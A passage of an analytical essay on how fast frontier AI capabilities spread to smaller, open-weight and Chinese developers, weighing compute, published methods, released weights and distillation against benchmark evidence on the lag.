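The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. In the last period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used about 5,000 times the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which is the basis for their headline figure of 80% to 90% at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the leftover term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. People who think hardware decides who leads can cite these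 figures as evidence.

The result is very different for a modest score of 15%. Among the major developers, the smallest model to reach that score initially took 10^23.1 FLOP to train (Google's Flan-UL2) and later 10^21.4 FLOP (Nvidia's Minitron 4B), a 50-fold fall. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. When the researchers also counted small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. The university group in the running example, with 10^23 FLOP, had slightly too little compute to train the first model but enough to train the second about 40 times.

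These findings are compatible because the access effect makes old capabilities cheap but doesn't provide the hardware for new ones. A small firm gains a lot from a 50-fold fall if it wants a decent model for sorting customer complaints, but very little if it wants to beat OpenAI.

People who think publication is irrelevant can also cite the study. The developer term covers good datasets, engineering and "teacher models", so part of the developer effect may be distillation. The shared term covers anything that improved models across the field, including better public data and released weights, so the 7.5x is not an estimate of how much published methods contributed.

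### Weak points in the estimates

The 7.5x estimate is also less certain than it looks. The study's coefficients put shared progress at 7.8x by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so they show no further progress after that. Using only the major developers' models lowers the estimate to 2.2x, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Splitting those models by compute gives about 1.7x for the smaller half and 51x for the larger half. This is weak evidence that big models gained far more from shared progress, because each half has only 61 models. When Mertens and colleagues tested all 809 models for a change in the value of compute over time, the increase they found was too small to distinguish from chance.

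The frontier result depends on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers used an outsider's estimate, acknowledged that such estimates are very uncertain, and repeated the analysis without them. In the repeated analysis, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model and compute still contributes most.

However, that check seems to overstate V3's training compute. It uses 10^25.8 FLOP, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3 × 10^24. The formula gives 10^25.8 if one counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The check therefore counts compute that a published method saved as compute that V3 used. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would contribute about 0.5 to V3's lead over Llama 2 in log-odds, instead of 1.5. The main result may well still hold, because nobody doubts that the frontier models used vastly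 more compute, but the check supports it much less than it appears to.

The 50-fold fall has a similar problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs, so the 10^21.4 FLOP figure probably leaves out most of the compute used to create it. The 8,000-fold figure is weaker still, because it appears in the paper only in passing, without the underlying results, and the smallest qualifying model among hundreds is likely to be one with a lucky score or a wrong token count.

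Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. With those models added back, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute. Results on a second test, of hard mathematics problems, were similar to those on MMLU-Pro, with shared progress worth 11x. But the data end in March 2025, before the release of most of the reasoning models that developers now compete with.

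### The meek models argument

If the cost of a given capability keeps falling, a developer that never raises its budget will still build better models over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Thompson, argues that such a developer's models will end up close to the best. The title's "meek" models are those built on a small budget.

The argument starts from a Chinchilla-type scaling law in which a model's loss is 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Two developers each begin with $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year. After t years the gap in loss is:

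1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × 10^20]^−0.155 − 1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t × 10^20]^−0.155

| Years | Leader's budget | Removable loss, $1,000 developer | Removable loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and has more than halved by year ten, even though the leader is then spending 336,000 times as much as the small developer. By then the leader has almost no removable loss left, while the small developer is still reducing its own.

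The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With OpenAI's older scaling law, where loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The 2.8 figure comes from the 2024 study whose lead author, Anson Ho, now doubts its method. A loss gap that looks small may still be easy to notice. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of text at the peak, and 30 in year ten, to be 95% sure which model was better.

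Gundlach and colleagues found convergence in real benchmark scores for people who run models, but not for people who train them. The best model available at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens was quickly catching up with the best model at any price. They used fixed model size as a rough proxy for a fixed training budget, and among models of the same size, the gap to the best model seemed constant or growing, though they call that evidence inconclusive.

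It makes sense that running costs matter more. Someone who can run a model ten times larger can use one that took about 100 times the compute to train, because under Chinchilla's rule the larger model is also trained on ten times the text. But someone else has to train that model and make it available, so this kind of catching up depends more on released weights or cheap subscriptions than on published methods.

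The researchers also admit that their argument may not hold for reinforcement learning or for training on AI-written data. Unlike a model that imitates human text, one that learns from its own attempts may not have a fixed limit to approach.

### Which gaps close

In a July 2026 sequel, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three meek models researchers, ask when the argument about loss also holds for measures people care about. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually disappears and "mighty" if it doesn't. In chess, playing strength is mighty because engines with more compute can keep getting stronger. The ability to beat humans is meek, since a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion and anyone who only wants to do that doesn't need a bigger machine.

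Their main example comes from METR, an organisation that rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. The length a leading model completes half the time has doubled about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues assume that a developer with a fixed budget started level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then followed the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

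| Years after GPT-4 | Task length at even odds, leader | Task length at even odds, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | nearly 100% | 97% |

By year ten the difference hardly matters to an engineer who checks the work every hour, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to delegate a whole project. The researchers present this as a stylised illustration, not a forecast, and warn that gaps may stay wide for a long time before they close.

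All of this assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in methods. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep some to itself, which could slow small developers substantially. But they argue that small developers still catch up in the long run, on meek measures, as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. They think scale-dependent methods also delay convergence without preventing it.

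That is mathematically correct, but the long run can be decades away. Suppose the leader in the $1,000 example keeps every new algorithm secret and the small developer gets only better hardware. The gap then peaks at 0.55 instead of 0.20, and takes about 43 years to shrink to the level it would otherwise reach in ten. This assumption is extreme, since small developers also invent things, but the example shows how much the meek models argument depends on methods being shared.

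### Reasoning training on a small budget

Researchers with little money have used shared methods to try to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, says universities and small companies could not afford what DeepSeek spent. It contrasts this with *s1* (2025), for which a group from Stanford and the University of Washington trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and cost a few tens of dollars. To make the model think for longer, the group added "Wait" whenever it was about to finish.

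A week later the group released s1.1, trained on the 1,000 examples with reasoning written by R1. It did as well on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest as a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. The social media company Sina Weibo spent more and got better results in mathematics with a much smaller model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which it described in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025).

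| Model | Parameters | Cost of reasoning training | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | $294,000 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| s1 | 32 billion | tens of dollars | 36.7 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 | 32 billion | tens of dollars | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepScaleR (Berkeley) | 1.5 billion | $4,500 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | $7,800 | 74.4 | 46.7 |

VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on the contest for less than 3% of the cost but scored 25 points lower on science questions. Its successor has the same strengths and weaknesses. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the new model scored 94.3 on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has over 200 times as many parameters. It also passed 123 of 128 attempts at recent programming contest problems. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 70.2, against 82.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.9 for Google's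 Gemini 3 Pro. The Weibo team suspects that a small model can learn to reason about problems whose answers can be checked, but that knowing many facts takes a lot of parameters.

Weibo's training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to questions the model gets right about half the time. For the 3B model, the team also used Alibaba's released weights and solutions written by stronger models. The team therefore relied on all three things a follower can borrow (methods, weights and outputs), so the scores don't show how far the published method alone would have taken it.

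Other work suggests that the borrowed weights matter most. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that all the base models tested could solve some mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. The small team, from two Singapore universities and a company lab, also improved a published method, GRPO. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a model can reduce the penalty by writing a longer answer. After correcting this flaw, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight A100 chips and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, but the team's run would cost only about $260 at the rates Weibo quotes for DeepScaleR.

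Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. Training changed the model's preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token was nearly always one the original model had ranked in its top five. Changing only those tokens in the original model's answers reproduced the trained model's accuracy. The researchers then developed a much simpler procedure that uses tens of problems and takes minutes on one chip. It matched full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

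If that is how this training works, it mostly helps a model choose well among answers it could already give. A university can do this training cheaply, but only because a company like Alibaba has paid for the pretraining and released the model. The finding may not extend to the much longer training runs at leading labs, and these experiments cover only mathematics.

Some attempts run into limits that a bigger budget would remove. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard problems but capped its answers at 4,096 tokens. The model often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and its performance got worse. Weibo, by comparison, allowed its 3-billion-parameter model 64,000 tokens. Training on long answers takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate so many of them. Olmo 3's answers in training averaged more than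 10,000 tokens, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that the later stages of training took 17 times as much energy for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version as for the ordinary one.

Universities also seem to get less out of the same methods. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* notes that small reasoning models from companies generally beat those from academic projects, and attributes this to unequal resources. On AIME 2024, Weibo's VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3, while many academic models built from the same base model scored below 20.

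### What malicious users gain

Mertens and colleagues warn that cheaper capabilities are also cheaper for criminals, but add that malicious users won't necessarily get the most advanced systems. How much that reduces the risk depends on the kind of harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities do most of their damage once a model is good enough at a task, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through a step towards a biological weapon. Such a model can still be dangerous when it is years behind the frontier.

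Suppose one of these capabilities takes 10^26 effective FLOP, and a group with 10^23 never increases its budget. At the rates in the meek models paper, better hardware and shared algorithms together would bring the capability within the group's reach in about five years. With better hardware alone, it would take about 20. Secrecy about methods could therefore considerably delay a group that trains its own models, but it wouldn't delay one that downloads a capable model somebody else has trained. Downloading a model is also much easier than training one.

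The cheap reasoning models are weak on GPQA, which tests graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. This suggests they would be poor advisers on weapons that require a lot of specialist knowledge. They are good at programming, so they may be more useful for cyberattacks. The outcome of a cyberattack often depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, and Fogelson and colleagues note that their framework can't be used to determine which side gains when both get better tools.

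Chip restrictions have the same problem as secrecy. For capabilities with a fixed threshold, Fogelson and colleagues expect restrictions to delay a rival but not stop it, as long as the rival's hardware and methods keep improving at all. Gundlach and colleagues see the delay as a "governance window" in which a few large developers can study dangerous capabilities and prepare defences before everyone else has them. But they add that those developers could also use the time to accumulate power.

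## Has the gap narrowed, and is publication the reason?

How long such a window lasts depends on how far behind the followers are. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and researchers disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Nearly all of these estimates track the best Chinese or open-weight model of the day, so they measure the lag of the strongest follower, not that of universities or small firms.

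### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a slope that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. In its usual form, the predicted score is:

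score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Fitting this equation to all the results at once puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed models, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open model as having caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant. Epoch AI later compared the two groups day by day from January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months. That falls within the earlier interval, so it is little evidence that the gap has changed.

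Requiring the open model to score strictly higher lengthens the lag for 2026 to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. No closed model had scored that high until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on 18 November 2025, so by the strict test the lag on 20 April was five months.

In a separate estimate using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

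The Chinese lag is longer than the open-weight lag partly because Epoch AI used a stricter test of catching up, and partly because American companies made some of the best open models. In mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so for a while there was no open-weight lag. But Meta was not short of compute, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

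### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found in its own evaluations in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, whose results varied a lot by subject. The model beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on a set of hacking challenges.

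CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, reported that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The Decoder added that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but CAISI's next result showed a smaller gap, which would not serve such an agenda well. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had about the same overall capabilities as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

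In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that open models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, but by only four to seven months in 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on 70 short tasks and a seven-month-old one on a long simulated attack. The gap in general capability also narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses data from outside AISI.

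### Does catch-up time keep halving?

The boldest claim that the gap is narrowing comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because old tests become too easy to show differences between new models. They measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and conclude that the time halved with each era.

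The table shows their cases. The last column is each catch-up time divided by the average interval between leading labs' releases in that era. That interval fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51.

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Equivalent in leading releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 20 months, counted from ChatGPT's launch | 2.9 |
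| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025 | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | 3.6 |

Three eras are weak evidence for the halving that Cloutier and colleagues call "remarkably consistent", and the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. The choice of starting model also matters. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of the first era, in seven months, faster than the catch-up at the start of the second era. Followers are still two to four releases behind, as they were in 2024, but that gap now spans less time because the leaders release models much more often, probably in smaller steps.

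A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models have recently lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. On both kinds, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

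This method tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's. Suppose a new open model raises the best open score on a test from 20% to 45%, and closed models crossed 25% ten months earlier and 45% five months earlier. Epoch AI would say the new model is five months behind. The forum analysis would count both gaps, which average 7.5 months. The average is a fair measure of how long the gaps lasted, but not of how old the new model's abilities are.

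### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this unsettled people who had been reassured by a Chinese lag of six to 12 months. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The list had no tests of hacking or of handling very long texts, and little serious mathematics.

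K3's lag behind the US frontier depends on the index used to measure it. According to scaling01, it trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. A preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

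K3 was much further from the frontier in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best US models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

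Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasted this with K3's strong scores ten weeks later. But those scores didn't measure hacking, and the institutes' results don't contradict Amodei's estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in other languages, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's figures also allow a comparison with GPT-5.5, which came out about two months before GLM-5.2:

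| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

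The gap is largest on the private test, but it is also wide on the two public hacking tests. Those tests are hard, and scores can't differ much on tests that both models nearly ace. So training to the test may explain only part of the difference between public and private benchmarks. The forum analysts also note that some private results may exaggerate the lag. For example, OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, and outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

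The table also shows why a percentage gap means little on its own. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the lowest on record. GLM-5.2 could be closer than that to GPT-5.5, or much further away, depending on the test.

Leading labs also have models that outsiders can't use, so measuring the lag from public releases misses the months before those releases. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company began a limited launch on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, wasn't released to the public until June.

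Such delays are not new, however. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They put the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. Counting from the end of training would lengthen China's 14-month lag behind GPT-4 to about 21 months and add at most about four months to a recent lag. Delays therefore make the lag look shorter than it is, but they don't explain why it fell after 2024.

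Most estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that followers have now, which leaves out gaps that are still open. scaling01 projects that, if current trends continue, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level between late December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to 11 months after its limited launch. That lag would be roughly twice the one measured for K3.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic's about 25. A six-month lag would equal 7 points at OpenAI's pace and 12.5 at Anthropic's. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may be widening. He could be right even if his company takes no longer than before to match each American model. He knows what his own lab can't yet do, but a Chinese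 lab that wants more chips has a reason to stress how far behind it is.

On balance, the Chinese lag fell substantially between early 2024 and early 2025. Since then it has probably stayed between four and ten months, depending on the test. Claims of a steady decline depend too much on which models and benchmarks one picks.

### What should secrecy have done to the lag?

The leading labs have disclosed much less about their methods since GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI's data reflect the change. Epoch has training compute estimates for most of the leading Chinese models of 2025, but none for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

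If followers had depended entirely on the leaders' new papers, an end to publication should have widened the gap considerably. Suppose the leaders had published nothing from the start of 2023, and followers had neither discovered new methods nor learned of any in other ways. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 3.2-fold improvement a year, the leaders' methods would have been about 33 times as efficient as the followers' by the start of 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would have added about 18 months to the lag, but the Chinese lag shrank.

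Followers therefore got good methods elsewhere or made up for the lack of them, though more openness might have shrunk the lag further. They also still use the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule, which the leaders published before they became secretive. The forum analysis finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, which is some evidence that secrecy is starting to have an effect, but tighter chip supplies or harder tasks could also have caused the growth.

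### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that published methods never mattered much. If so, followers should catch up about as fast on undocumented methods as on documented ones. DeepSeek's R1 fits this well, since it matched o1 in four months without a paper from OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as the normal pattern, in which a lab makes an advance and others reverse-engineer it. But if published methods matter little, it is harder to explain why labs adopted and adapted DeepSeek's.

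Papers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other open labs may instead have replaced the leaders' papers. If so, several followers should reach similar levels soon after one of them publishes, and all should slow down if the open labs stop publishing. CAISI noted in December 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier, which fits the first prediction. But this better explains how followers catch up with one another than how they catch up with the leaders, who can read the same papers.

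Distillation would also bring followers closer together, because several of them can learn from the same American model. Unlike the other explanations, it predicts that followers should take longest to match models that the leaders keep to themselves, because they can't distil a model they can't use. The lag should also grow if American companies manage to block distillation. Scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, and suggests distillation as one possible reason. Others include training for the index and catching up being easier than leading. R1 is also hard to explain by distillation, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its customers.

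The remaining explanation is that followers' compute kept pace with leaders'. If so, the lag should stay about the same regardless of what anyone publishes, and grow only if leaders' compute grows faster than followers'. Epoch AI's compute estimates allow a rough check of this, though the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Date | US model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chinese model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
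|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yi-34B | 6.1 × 10^23 | 34 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9 |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 14 |

The ratio fell sharply around the time Chinese models caught up with GPT-4, then stayed near ten. This fits the history of the lag better than any change in publishing does. It also fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains much of the difference between models' scores. But the ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 100 times the compute of Qwen3-235B, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the ECI.

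A steady ratio doesn't explain why the lag is so short. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold disadvantage should mean a lag of 12 months. A lag of four to eight months implies a disadvantage of only about twofold to fivefold, so something has offset the remaining factor of roughly two to five. Better methods could do that, whether the followers invented them or read about them. So could distillation, which Anson Ho guesses reduces the compute a compute-poor lab needs several-fold. Scores that overstate followers' abilities could also account for some of it.

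The next year or two may make it easier to tell these explanations apart, because compute and access are both changing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls China's deficit in computing power "large and growing". In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

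A nine-month lag would be within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023. If the lag grows that much while DeepSeek and others keep publishing, open papers evidently aren't enough to keep followers close. It would be harder to tell whether followers lacked chips or access to American models' answers, because the US is restricting both at once.
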